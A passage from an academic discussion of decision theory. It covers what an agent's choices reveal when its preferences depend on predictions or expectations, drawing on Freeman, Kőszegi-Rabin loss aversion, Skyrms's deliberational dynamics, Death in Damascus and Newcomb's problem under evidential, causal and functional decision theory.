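*Restricted Transitivity* concerns pairs where the agent chooses x over y, but chooses y from some larger menu that includes x. Both options are then equilibria in the pair, so choosing x reveals that x is worth at least as much when the agent expects x as y is when it expects y. The axiom requires that if a chain of these comparisons leads from x down to w, and the agent chooses x from some menu that includes w, then it may choose x when only x and w are available.

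| What the agent may choose | Alpha | Expansion | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ratifiable act | holds | holds | can fail |
| The ratifiable acts with the highest V | can fail | holds | can fail |
| The acts with the highest V | holds | holds | holds |

These restrictions rule out some choices that people actually make. In the attraction effect, for example, people choose x over y and x over z in pairs, but choose y from all three because z is a visibly worse version of y. This violates Expansion, so an observer who saw it could conclude that the agent was not choosing the best of its equilibria, whatever its utilities were.

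Freeman also proves that if choices from pairs are transitive, counting ties, and the record satisfies Expansion and either alpha or Weak WARP, then one complete and transitive ranking explains the whole record. An agent of either kind that violates WARP must therefore choose intransitively among some pairs, so choices from pairs are enough to detect a departure from a fixed ranking.

### What a violation of WARP reveals

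If an ordinary agent violates WARP, the observer can't construct a utility function for it, but in Freeman's model a violation is some of the most useful evidence available. Suppose an observer knows that the agent takes the ratifiable act with the highest V, but doesn't know the payoffs. The observer sees the agent choose X from {X, Y} and Y from {X, Y, Z}.

The agent chose Y from the full menu, so Y is ratifiable there, and therefore also in the pair. But the agent chose X from the pair, so V(X) is greater than V(Y). It would therefore have chosen X from the full menu too if X had been ratifiable there, so X was not. The full menu adds only Z, so an agent that expects to choose X must value Z more than X. These conclusions match the table, where V(X) is 3, V(Y) is 2, and an agent expecting to choose X values Z at 4.

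The observer could infer from the cycle in the pairs alone that ratifiability and V conflict somewhere, but not which of the three choices ratifiability decided and which V decided.

Even the full record of choices leaves much of the agent's utility function undetermined. Suppose the bottom row of the table, the payoffs when the predictor foresaw Z, were instead 0 for X, 101 for Y and 100 for Z. Z would then have by far the highest V, but it would not be ratifiable when Y is available, because an agent expecting to choose Z would switch to Y for 101. The agent would still choose X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X, and Y from all three, so the observer can't tell whether getting Z as predicted is worth 1 to the agent or 100.

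More kinds of data would help. An agent that understood its own situation would rather face {X, Y}, where it gets 3, than {X, Y, Z}, where it gets 2. Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, considers an observer who can also see how the agent ranks menus. In his model the agent strictly prefers a smaller menu when it contains something the agent would choose from the larger one, but the agent chooses something else from it. That preference confirms directly that V(X) is greater than V(Y). (Whether anyone could profit from the agent's willingness to give up options is a separate matter.)

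### Loss-averse Larry

Freeman's "Loss-averse Larry" makes the same choices as the agent facing the predictor, but nobody predicts what he will do. His tastes follow a formula from Kőszegi and Rabin. If F is the lottery a person faces and G is the lottery she expected, then for a single good such as money

v(F|G) = sum over x of F(x)m(x) + sum over x and y of F(x)G(y)μ(m(x) − m(y)).

F(x) is the probability that she gets x, and G(y) is the probability she expected of getting y. The function m gives consumption utility, and μ converts the difference between what she gets and what she might have got into a feeling of gain or loss. With several goods, she compares each one separately and adds the results.

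For Larry every dollar has a consumption utility of 1, a gain counts at face value and a loss counts three times. He chooses among three lotteries:

- *Safe* pays $1,000 for certain.
- *Even* pays $0 or $2,900, each with probability 1/2.
- *Spread* pays $0 with probability 1/2, $2,000 with probability 1/4 and $4,100 with probability 1/4.

Suppose he expects Safe and considers Even. Even pays $1,450 on average. Half the time he would get $1,900 more than he expected, which adds 950. The other half he would get $1,000 less, which counts as 3,000 and subtracts 1,500. The total is 900, which is less than the 1,000 from Safe, so he would rather stay with Safe. The other values come from the same calculation.

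| Lottery Larry expects | Value of Safe | Value of Even | Value of Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Even | −1,350 | 0 | −75 |
| Spread | −1,575 | −450 | −262.5 |

When only Safe and Even are available, both are equilibria, and Safe is better, at 1,000 against 0. When only Even and Spread are available, both are equilibria, and Even is better. Between Safe and Spread, Larry would switch if he expected to choose Safe, so he chooses Spread. From all three, he chooses Even. Safe, Even and Spread therefore correspond to X, Y and Z.

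If Larry's expectation were fixed, he would have an ordinary ranking, given by one row of the table. The economists Blow and Crawford make this point about reference-dependent preferences in general, and conclude that they are not inherently irrational. Larry's cycle appears only because each menu changes what he can consistently expect to do.

An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether the agent was Larry or someone facing a predictor. The same problem arises for any table of values v(y|x) with finitely many options. A perfect predictor could give utility v(y|x) to an agent that does y after the predictor foresaw x. Then U(y|x) equals v(y|x), and an agent with fixed tastes makes exactly the same choices as one with shifting tastes. Conversely, any table of conditional causal utilities can serve as a description of tastes. Even a complete record of choices from menus cannot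 distinguish the two without further assumptions about the situation or the shape of the utilities.

Freeman reports that Gul and Pesendorfer show that any choices that fit the personal equilibria of some v also fit a v that follows Kőszegi and Rabin's formula. This result relies on the formula's treatment of goods as bundles of separately valued qualities. If the observer may invent the qualities to fit the choices, the formula rules out no further choices. It becomes restrictive when the observer knows what the qualities are, as with Larry, who cares only about money.

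### When the theorems apply to predictors

For an agent facing a predictor, the theorems hold only if every menu contains a ratifiable act and U(B|A) doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.

Freeman assumes that an equilibrium always exists, and proves it for many loss-averse people. The proof uses a condition that rules out cycles. If someone expecting x₀ would switch to x₁, someone expecting x₁ would switch to x₂, and so on up to xₙ, then someone expecting xₙ must not want to switch back to x₀. Freeman shows that the Kőszegi and Rabin formula meets this condition whenever μ has one constant slope for gains and a steeper constant slope for losses. Larry therefore always has an equilibrium on a finite menu without randomizing.

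Cases involving a predictor can easily violate the condition. In Death in Damascus, for example, a man who expects to be in either city would switch to the other. Neither city withstands the other, so the relation behind Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem is incomplete.

If every act is forbidden when none is ratifiable, the choice function selects nothing. Schwarz considers waiving the ratifiability requirement in these cases, so that every act is allowed, but this can break Expansion. Suppose the predictor is perfect in the three-shell example from the last section. When only shells 1 and 2 are available, both are ratifiable. When only shells 2 and 3 are available, neither is, so the agent may choose either. When all three are available, only shell 1 is ratifiable. The agent may therefore choose shell 2 from {1, 2} and from {2, 3}, but not from their union.

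Randomizing often restores an equilibrium if the predictor can't foresee the result. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an example in which an agent that follows causal decision theory can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor first simulates the agent. If the simulation takes a box, the predictor puts $3 in the other one. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor puts the $3 in a box chosen at random.

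None of the three ordinary acts is ratifiable. An agent that learns it will take one box expects the money to be in the other. An agent that learns it will take neither expects each box to hold $3 with probability 1/2, so a box is worth $1.50 and costs $1. If the agent and its simulation can randomize independently, choosing each box half the time earns 50 cents on average. If they can't, any box the agent takes will be empty, so the policy that earns most is to take neither, even though that act isn't ratifiable.

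Adding randomized acts also changes what the axioms apply to. A menu of X and Y now contains every mixture of X and Y. The union of that menu with the mixtures of Y and Z contains no mixture of X and Z, so it is smaller than the menu the agent faces when all three acts are available. Expansion therefore doesn't constrain the agent's choice from the full menu. An observer would have to treat each mixture as an option and estimate which one the agent chose from how often it does each act.

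The other condition holds automatically with a perfect predictor and fixed payoffs, because an agent that learns A knows exactly which row of the payoff table applies. It can fail when the predictor makes mistakes, because adding an option adds another wrong prediction the predictor could make.

Suppose a predictor is right 60 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other available acts, each with equal probability. A always yields 1, B yields 3 if the predictor named B and 0 otherwise, and C always yields 0. If only A and B are available, an agent that learns it will do A assigns probability 0.4 to the predictor having named B. B is then worth 1.2, more than A, so A is not ratifiable. If C is also available, half of the predictor's mistakes name C. The probability that it named B drops to 0.2, B is worth 0.6, and A becomes ratifiable. The agent may therefore choose A from the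 larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates alpha.

Expansion can fail in the same way. Suppose B instead pays 6 if the predictor predicted C, and nothing otherwise. A is ratifiable against B alone, because the predictor never predicts an unavailable act, and it is also ratifiable against C alone. With all three available, an agent that learns it will do A assigns probability 0.2 to the predictor having predicted C, so B is worth 1.2 and A is no longer ratifiable. To test for ratifiable choice with alpha or Expansion, an observer therefore has to know how the predictor's mistakes change with the menu.

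### Expectations and Independence

Arrow's axioms concern only which options an agent chooses. To measure utility on a scale, an observer also needs Independence, which expectation-dependent agents violate in a characteristic way.

Freeman states a version for whole menus. Suppose a person would choose a pen over a mug. She then learns that she will get a mug with probability 0.9 whatever she does, and otherwise will get whichever of the two she chooses in advance. Independence requires her to choose the pen again, and it would require the same if the fixed prize were a pen. But the prize she is likely to get anyway determines what she expects, which affects what she wants.

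To see this in the Kőszegi and Rabin formula, let a mug and a pen each have a consumption utility of 1, and weigh losses three times as heavily as gains. Suppose that she plans to choose the pen when a mug is the likely prize. She then expects a mug with probability 0.9 and a pen with probability 0.1. Her values when the choice takes effect are:

mug: 1 + 0.1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.8

pen: 1 + 0.9 − 3 × 0.9 = −0.8.

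She would rather have the mug, so her plan to choose the pen is not an equilibrium. If the fixed prize is a mug with probability only 0.1, a plan to choose the pen makes her expect a pen with probability 0.9. The two values then swap, so she would rather have the pen, and the plan is an equilibrium.

A predictor can also make an agent with fixed tastes violate independence. Suppose the payoffs for X, Y and Z are as before, but a machine carries out Y with probability 0.9 whatever the agent chooses, and the agent's choice between X and Y takes effect otherwise. The predictor foresees whichever act is most likely overall, which is now Y. The agent gets 2 from choosing Y and 0 from choosing X, so it chooses Y. If the machine carries out X instead, the predictor foresees X, and the agent chooses X. Independence requires the agent to make the same choice in both cases.

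There may be a deeper conflict between Independence and stable advice. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible decision theory can both give recommendations that stay the same during deliberation and satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of Independence for acts.

In Freeman's model for lotteries, any agent that violates WARP also violates Independence, but an agent can violate Independence without violating WARP. A person may therefore pass every test based on choices from simple menus and still have preferences that depend on her expectations.

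The observer can use the same lottery structure to measure those preferences. The observer offers the person a choice between q and r that takes effect with only a tiny probability, and otherwise gives her p. Her expectation is then almost exactly p whichever she chooses, so her choice reveals how she ranks q and r when she expects p. Freeman adds axioms that require these nearly fixed-expectation choices to be transitive and to agree with her choices from other menus. When these axioms hold along with versions of the earlier ones, her choices determine how she ranks lotteries under each expectation. This is much more than the observer could learn from the menus of X, Y and Z. The later version, *Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence and Choice Under Risk* (Freeman, 2019), likewise concludes that the model can be tested on choices among risky options.

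### Do expectations change what people choose?

Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, report an experiment much like the mug and pen example. They gave every subject a mug and asked whether they would rather keep it or exchange it for a pen. One group had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the mug whatever they answered, and the other had a 10 per cent chance. Otherwise, subjects got what they chose. According to Freeman, 77 per cent of the first group chose the mug, compared with 43 per cent of the second.

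Everyone had been given a mug, so ownership alone can't explain the gap. We would expect this gap if people become attached to what they think they will get. But the first group's choice had only a one in ten chance of making any difference, and people who take a decision less seriously might be more inclined to leave things as they are.

In their other experiment, Ericson and Fuster randomly gave subjects a high or a low probability of obtaining an item and asked how much money they would accept in place of it. Subjects with the high probability valued the item 20 to 30 per cent more.

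Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, got a different result. They also used mugs and pens, in two laboratory experiments, but treated the two goods symmetrically, so nobody started out owning either. The groups differed only in the probabilities with which subjects expected to own each good. Heffetz and List found no evidence that expectations alone could produce any of the *endowment effect*, the tendency of people to value a thing more once they have been given it. In theory, their set-up and Ericson and Fuster's exchange experiment should have given the same result. One possible reason they didn't is that starting out with the mug matters in a way the formula leaves out.

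Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, acknowledge that recent work has questioned both how robust the endowment effect is in the laboratory and how much it matters outside it. Other researchers have looked for predictions that do not follow from ownership alone. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) uses markets in which the experimenters sometimes force an exchange. If expectations set the reference point, people should become more willing to trade as a forced exchange becomes more likely, because they have begun to expect the other good.

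*Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* describes the tests of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory as mixed overall, although early experiments on exchange and effort found effects in the predicted direction. Differences between people could explain some of the mixed results. If a person gave losses only a third of the weight of gains, the calculation for the mug and the pen would reverse, and expecting a mug would make her prefer the pen. A group with both kinds of people might show no average effect, even if expectations changed everyone's preferences.

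## What do choices reveal if the agent deliberates until its preferences settle?

The man in Damascus has no ratifiable city, so an observer can't use the rules in the last section to predict where he will go. Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) approaches such cases by following the agent's reasoning. If the man keeps reconsidering as his expectations shift, his preferences may settle, and the point where they settle depends on his outcome utilities. An observer might then be able to infer those utilities from his behaviour.

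### How the deliberation runs

An undecided agent has some credence in each of its acts, and these credences make up its *state of indecision*. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, presents Skyrms's model, which amounts to a loop:

1. The agent calculates U for each act from its current probabilities for the states.
2. It calculates the *status quo*, the average of these values weighted by its act credences.
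3. It raises its credence in acts that are better than the status quo and lowers its credence in others.
4. It updates its probabilities for the states to fit the new act credences, and returns to step 1.

A *deliberational equilibrium* is a state that the loop leaves unchanged. After step 1, the agent knows that further thought might change its decision, so it keeps deliberating instead of doing the act that currently looks best. Skyrms holds that stopping there would be incoherent as long as further thought has no drawbacks.

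Step 3 needs an exact rule. Joyce gives one as an example, which requires all the utilities to be positive:

new credence in A = old credence in A × U(A) / status quo.

Suppose the man starts with credence 0.5 in going to Aleppo. With the payoffs used so far and a book that is right 90 per cent of the time, Aleppo is worth 1 to him, Damascus 0.5 and the status quo 0.75. His credence in Aleppo rises to 0.5 × 1/0.75, or 0.667. This raises the probability that the book names Aleppo from 0.5 to 0.633, which makes Aleppo less attractive in the next round.

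| Round | Credence in Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.698 | 0.683 | 0.659 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.706 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| Equilibrium | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

If he starts at 0.9 instead, his credence falls to 0.798, then 0.737, then 0.716, and approaches the same value from above.

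An observer doesn't need to know the exact rule to find the equilibrium. Skyrms says a rule *seeks the good* if it raises the credence only of acts that are better than the status quo, and raises their total credence whenever there are any. All such rules have the same equilibria, the states in which no act is better than the status quo. Joyce's rule seeks the good if the agent starts with some credence in every act. It can't raise a credence of 0, so a man certain of staying in Damascus would never reconsider, however much better Aleppo looked.

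The path to equilibrium is a poor guide to utilities. Adding 10 to every outcome utility is a harmless rescaling, but it slows the man down, so that his first step takes him from 0.5 to only 0.512. Other rules may never arrive. Skyrms also uses one based on John Nash's work, in which

new credence in A = (k × old credence in A + excess of A) / (k + total excess).

The excess of an act is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't, and k measures the agent's caution. With k at 0.1, a man whose probability of choosing one act starts at 0.5 jumps to 0.86, drops to 0.21, and eventually swings between about 0.93 and 0.16. Armendt notes that in Death in Damascus, continuous adjustment that seeks the good always reaches equilibrium. Adjustment in separate steps reaches it under plausible conditions, for example if the agent's changes of mind shrink over time.

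### Working back from frequencies

At equilibrium the two cities must be equally good, because otherwise the man would keep leaning further towards the better one. Aleppo is better than Damascus by 1.7 − 2.4p, where p is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, so the equilibrium is at p = 17/24, or about 0.71.

Now suppose an observer watches him face this problem many times, starting afresh each time, and that the share of trips to Aleppo matches his equilibrium credence that he will go there. The observer knows that he thinks the book is 90 per cent accurate, but not how much he values survival in each city. The observer can treat this share like the setting of a chance device. A share of 17/24 again gives the correct payoff ratio (Aleppo's value divided by Damascus's) of 2.

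For a book with any accuracy r above one half, the probability that it names Aleppo is

q = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)p,

and the payoff ratio is q/(1 − q). An observer could read a device's setting directly, but here has to assume that the man's behaviour matches his credences.

The method works only if the predictor is accurate enough to keep the agent undecided. Since q can't be lower than 1 − r or higher than r, the cities can tie only when the payoff ratio is between (1 − r)/r and r/(1 − r). At an accuracy of 0.9, this range is 1/9 to 9. At 0.6, it is 2/3 to 1.5, which excludes the man's ratio of 2. He then always goes to Aleppo, because it is better at every credence. The observer can conclude only that the ratio is at least 1.5, since any higher ratio would lead to the same behaviour.

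Even within the range, the estimate needs a lot of data. After 100 choices at a true frequency of 17/24, an error of two standard errors either way would put the estimated ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.8. In Soares and Levinstein's version, where the predictor is perfect and fleeing costs $1, the equilibrium credence in fleeing is 0.4995. The observer would need about a million choices to bring the standard error down to 0.0005, the difference between 0.4995 and one half.

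The predictor's accuracy also has to be fixed. If Death were instead another deliberator choosing where to wait, the man's frequencies would no longer reflect his own payoffs. Pacuit reports that when deliberators reason by emulating each other's calculations, with the same initial probabilities and common knowledge of their methods, their joint equilibria are Nash equilibria. Suppose Death wants only to find the man and doesn't care where. In equilibrium, the man must then go to each city half the time, whatever survival is worth to him, because otherwise Death would always wait in the city he chose more often. The man's payoffs affect Death's choices instead, so an observer would have to infer his utilities from how often Death waits in each city. With a ratio of 2, for example, Death waits in Aleppo two thirds of the time.

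Finally, the calculation assumes that the man's choice remains equally good evidence about the book throughout his deliberation. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) questions this assumption for evidential decision theorists facing Newcomb's problem. He argues that as such agents learn more about their own beliefs and desires, their choice may become weaker evidence about the prediction. He also asks why a sophisticated agent should stop deliberating when two acts become equally good, since there may be more to learn while acts and states remain correlated.

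The same could happen in the Damascus case. If the man came to think there was a 0.5 probability that the book named Aleppo, whichever city he chose, he would go to Aleppo every time. An observer who still assumed an accuracy of 0.9 would infer a payoff ratio of at least 9, but the man's choices would show only that the ratio is at least 1.

### When the starting point decides

In Death in Damascus, the man reaches the same equilibrium from any starting credence between 0 and 1 under Joyce's rule. In the Nice Demon, which pays 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 if the demon predicts the act correctly, the equilibrium depends on the starting credence. If the agent's credence in Act 1 starts at 0.9, Joyce's rule raises it to 0.976 and then 0.999. If it starts at 0.5, the rule lowers it to 0.333, 0.111 and 0.008. The acts tie at a third equilibrium, 2/3, but it is unstable because any small shift away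 from it grows.

An agent that starts above 2/3 therefore settles on the worse act. Arntzenius (2007) allows for this in *No Regrets*, which develops a version of causal decision theory based on Skyrms's model. Arntzenius says that when there are several equilibria, the one an agent reaches could depend on its initial credences and update rule, and might have a lower utility than another.

More observations of the same kind don't help. A thousand agents that start at 0.9 will all choose Act 1. If the starting points vary, the share of agents that choose Act 1 is the share that start above 2/3.

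An observer who knows the starting credence can infer a little more. An agent that starts at 0.9 and settles on Act 1 must value its prize at no less than 1/9 of the prize for Act 2. If the observer can also vary the starting credence and find the point where the choice switches, 2/3, the two prizes must satisfy

2/3 × (prize for Act 1) = 1/3 × (prize for Act 2),

which gives the correct ratio.

The starting point can also make it hard to tell which decision rule an agent uses. Huttegger describes Skyrms's model of an evidential decision theorist deliberating about Newcomb's problem. In this model, the agent's choice becomes weaker evidence about the prediction as the agent nears certainty about either option. An agent that starts out nearly sure of taking both boxes becomes certain of it, while many others settle just short of certainty that they will take one. In Huttegger's own model,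 the agent keeps learning about itself even when the options tie, and it always ends up taking both. So seeing an agent take both boxes doesn't show that it ranks acts by U.

### One set of utilities, two equilibria

Joyce's version of Mary's shooting problem shows that two agents with the same utilities and starting beliefs can also settle at different credences. The shooter misses exactly when she has the lesion, so with the same payoffs as before (10 for a hit, −10 for a miss and 0 for holding back)

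U(shoot) = 10 − 20 × P(lesion).

Shooting and not shooting have equal expected utility when the shooter's credence that she has the lesion is 1/2. Her credence that she will shoot at that point depends on how she updates her other beliefs when her credences about her acts change.

Under *free updating*, her probability for the lesion stays at 0.75 given that she shoots and 0.125 given that she holds back. If s is her credence that she will shoot, her credence in the lesion is 0.125 + 0.625s. Equilibrium requires this to be 0.5, so s is 0.6.

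Under *constrained updating*, she instead keeps her probability of shooting at 0.7 given that she has the lesion and 0.1 given that she doesn't. Her equilibrium credence in shooting is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

| Her probability for | At the start | Free equilibrium | Constrained equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the lesion | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shooting | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lesion, if she shoots | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
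| Lesion, if she holds back | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Shooting, if she has the lesion | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Shooting, if she doesn't | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Someone who updates freely takes her inclination to shoot as a sign that she is more likely to shoot than most people, whether or not she has the lesion. Joyce associates this with a libertarian view of free will, on which background causes don't restrict her choice. Someone who uses constrained updating thinks the statistics apply to her as much as to anyone, which fits a compatibilist view. Joyce prefers constrained updating here, but says he has no principled argument against updating freely.

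An observer who guesses wrong can badly misjudge her utilities. Let a hit be worth h and a miss cost m. At equilibrium, h/m equals the probability that she has the lesion divided by the probability that she doesn't. The true value is 1. Suppose her frequency of shooting matches her credence:

| How she updates | Frequency of shooting | What the observer assumes | Inferred P(lesion) | Inferred h/m |
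|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.4 | Free | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Free | 0.6 | Constrained | 0.833 | 5 |

In the second row, the observer concludes that she values a hit five times as much as she minds a miss.

The payoffs and statistics alone don't determine which way of updating is right. Lauro and Huttegger (2020) make the related point in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* that a decision problem can leave some qualitative features of rational deliberation undetermined.

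The observer can't avoid the difficulty by giving her a chance device and reading its setting, as in Damascus. Joyce points out that if the device works independently of the lesion, deciding to use it is no evidence that she has the lesion. Her probability for the lesion stays at 0.3, so she would rather shoot than use the device.

### Acting before preferences settle

An agent might also act before it reaches equilibrium. Joyce, Arntzenius and Armendt all accept that the agent should evaluate its acts by their current U, but they disagree about when it may act on that evaluation.

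Joyce thinks the agent must wait until its preferences settle before it acts. It must have taken account of all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, and it must be able to believe that it will do whatever it judges best. Under constrained updating, shooting looks better than holding back only while the shooter's credence in shooting is below 0.4. If she acted on that judgement, she would be relying on the belief that she probably won't do what she judges best. She can satisfy both conditions only at equilibrium.

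Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium, because it never has the wrong credences, and that Skyrms's loop only helps us see that an equilibrium exists. Arntzenius wants to avoid decisions that an agent can foresee regretting, and he suggests that making a mixed decision just means having certain credences in one's acts at the end of deliberation. Decision theory would then evaluate those credences rather than the acts themselves, which he admits is odd. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's account instead.

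Armendt thinks both accounts add an unnecessary requirement to causal decision theory. In his view, the agent may act at any stage on the utilities it has then. Deliberation takes time that the agent could use for something else, so stopping early can be rational. He accepts that the agent may foresee regretting its choice, since in these problems it would come to regret either act. Joyce agrees with him about regret, and Armendt says Joyce would also agree that an agent can stop early when further deliberation would take too much time or effort.

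Armendt sees little practical difference between the three accounts, but an observer could see a large one. Suppose something always interrupts the man in Damascus before he reaches equilibrium, and he does what looks best at that moment. Under Joyce's rule, if he starts at 0.5, Aleppo looks better in every round, so he always goes there. If he starts at 0.9, Damascus looks better in every round, so he always stays. An observer who mistook these records for equilibrium behaviour would infer a payoff ratio of at least 9 from the first and at most 1/9 from the second.

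If the observer knows that the man acts early and where he started, the observer can draw weaker but correct conclusions from his choices. Going to Aleppo after starting at 0.5 implies a ratio of at least 1. Staying in Damascus after starting at 0.9 implies a ratio of at most about 4.6, because he initially gave a probability of 0.82 to the book naming Aleppo.

### Picking between equals

At equilibrium, every act the agent still takes seriously has the same U. Joyce says the agent can then rationally do any of them, and that its final act is *picking*, which doesn't express a judgement that one act is better than the others. A man who picks Aleppo doesn't prefer it to Damascus, even though his credence that he would go to Aleppo was 0.71.

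Joyce interprets these unequal credences as predictions during deliberation, but at equilibrium as measures of how strongly the agent is motivated towards each act. To the extent that the strength of its motives determines what it does, the agent expects to behave as if it were randomizing with those probabilities. But it needn't believe that it will actually choose each act with that probability. Joyce therefore supports the assumption that frequencies match credences only for agents whose motives determine how they choose.

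The link doesn't hold if the agent picks in other ways. A man who always resolves ties in favour of the city he thought of first might go to Aleppo every time, and an observer would again infer a ratio of at least 9. Armendt adds that the equilibrium is very hard to work out when payoffs are uneven, and suggests that an agent which recognises that deliberation will end in a tie should "just pick". An agent that does this may never have had a credence of 17/24.

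Joyce's example shows that frequencies and credences can differ across a whole population. He considers the possibility that the lesion affects how people pick once they reach equilibrium, so that 70 per cent of those with it shoot and 10 per cent of the rest do. Everyone who uses constrained updating then has an equilibrium credence of 0.4 in shooting, but only 28 per cent of them shoot. An observer who took 0.28 to be their credence would infer that they give the lesion a probability of 0.3, and would conclude that they value a hit less than half as much as they mind a miss. In fact, they weigh the two equally.

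The usual test for ties also fails. It adds a small bonus to one option, which an ordinary indifferent agent then takes. Suppose we offer the man a bonus worth 0.1 for going to Aleppo, whether or not he survives. He deliberates again, his equilibrium credence in Aleppo rises from 0.71 to 0.75, and the cities tie once more. He may still pick Damascus, and the observer could easily mistake his indifference for an inability to compare the cities.

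A single choice therefore reveals very little if the man is picking. If the book is 90 per cent accurate, one trip to Aleppo shows only that Aleppo was a live option at equilibrium, so the payoff ratio is more than 1/9. If he stays in Damascus on another occasion, the ratio must be less than 9. These bounds hold however he picks. If the book were right 60 per cent of the time, seeing him choose each city once would narrow the ratio to between 2/3 and 1.5. If the book were perfect, both cities would be live options at any positive ratio, so the two choices would reveal nothing about it.

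## Do other decision rules give a stable ranking of acts?

An agent that ranks acts by U can change its choice for trivial reasons. In an example from Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, a fairy godmother has left a cake in Aleppo or Damascus, wherever she predicted the agent would go. She is right with probability 0.6 if the agent goes to Aleppo and 0.9 if it goes to Damascus. If the cake is worth 10 and a is the agent's act credence in Aleppo, then

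U(Aleppo) = 1 + 5a

U(Damascus) = 9 − 5a.

Suppose the agent always starts by considering its options equally likely. With one road to each city, a is 1/2 and Damascus is better, by 6.5 to 3.5. With five equally good roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, a is 5/6 and Aleppo is better, by about 5.2 to 4.8. The agent rejects a road to Aleppo when it is the only road there, but may take the same road when there are four more like it, which violates WARP.

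Gallow's main objection to U is that the agent can foresee its own changes of mind. It already knows what it would learn by deciding to go to Aleppo, so it could take that into account before it decides. Several rules do this and evaluate acts without using act credences. For each rule, an observer needs to know whether the agent's choices satisfy WARP and which utilities they reveal.

### Ranking acts as news

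An evidential decision theorist ranks acts by their evidential value, V(A). If the probabilities of the states given each act stay fixed, V(A) doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to do A, except that the probabilities given A may be undefined if the agent is certain it won't do A. If these conditional probabilities also stay fixed from menu to menu, so does each act's value, and the agent's choices satisfy WARP.

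In the example with X, Y and Z, such an agent's choices reveal only the order of the three payoffs for correctly predicted acts, as in a choice-acclimating equilibrium. The other six payoffs make no difference because the predictor is perfect, which gives them probability zero. For example, the payoff for choosing Z when the predictor has predicted X is 4, but the agent would still choose X over Z if that payoff were 4 million.

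An observer can learn about these payoffs if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose only X and Z are available and the predictor is right with probability r. Then V(X) = 3r and V(Z) = r + 4(1 − r), so the agent prefers X when r is above 2/3 and Z when it is below. An observer who already knew the other payoffs for this pair could find the accuracy at which the agent switches and solve for the payoff of 4.

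A fallible predictor can also make V depend on the menu. In the earlier example, where the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, A always pays 1, C pays nothing, and B pays 6 only if the predictor named C. When only A and B are available, V(B) is 0 and the agent chooses A. When C is also available, the predictor mistakenly names C with probability 0.2 if the agent chooses B, so V(B) is 1.2 and the agent chooses B. These choices violate both alpha and WARP, although the agent maximises V each time.

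The conditional probabilities may also change while the agent deliberates. In Newcomb's problem,

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × g − 1,000,

where g is the difference between the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both. In Skyrms's model, as Huttegger describes it, g shrinks to zero as the agent nears certainty, and once it falls below 0.001, taking both boxes has the higher V. An evidential ranking can therefore reverse during deliberation too.

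### Why the menu usually matters

Evidential decision theory ignores most of the payoff table. Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, proves that if an agent ranks acts by a single score calculated from the conditional causal utilities, no rule can use more of the table than evidential decision theory does and still compare any two acts the same way on every menu.

Suppose that whether A scores above B depends only on U(A|A), U(B|B), U(B|A) and U(A|B), and not on any third act. The proof shows that U(B|A) and U(A|B) can't matter either:

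1. Add an act C such that U(A|A), U(C|C), U(C|A) and U(A|C) are all equal. Nothing distinguishes A from C when we compare them, so they have the same score.
2. A therefore compares with B exactly as C does.
3. The comparison of C with B may depend on U(B|C) and U(C|B), but we can set these to any numbers we like without affecting step 1.
4. The result has to be the same for all of these numbers, so the comparison can depend only on U(A|A) and U(B|B).

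These are V(A) and V(B). This leaves only evidential decision theory, apart from odd rules such as one that scores every act equally. An agent that cares how its act compares with what else it could have done must either let third options affect how it compares two acts or do without a single score. Podgorski, who thinks a rational agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, gives up the single score.

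### Choosing a policy

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, changes what the agent ranks. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results wherever that function is at work, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. MacDermott and colleagues write the three theories side by side:

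| Theory | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Evidential | E[utility given act, observations] |
| Causal | E[utility given do(act), observations] |
| Functional | E[utility given do(decision rule)] |

E is expected value, and "do" means setting something from outside instead of learning that it is so. A *decision rule*, or policy, specifies an act for each thing the agent might observe. The functional formula leaves out what the agent has observed.

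In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it foresees that the agent would take only that box on seeing the money. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes gets 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 on average. An agent that takes one box when it sees the million, and both when it doesn't, gets 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A functional decision theorist therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million. Evidential and causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice gives them no evidence about money they can already see.

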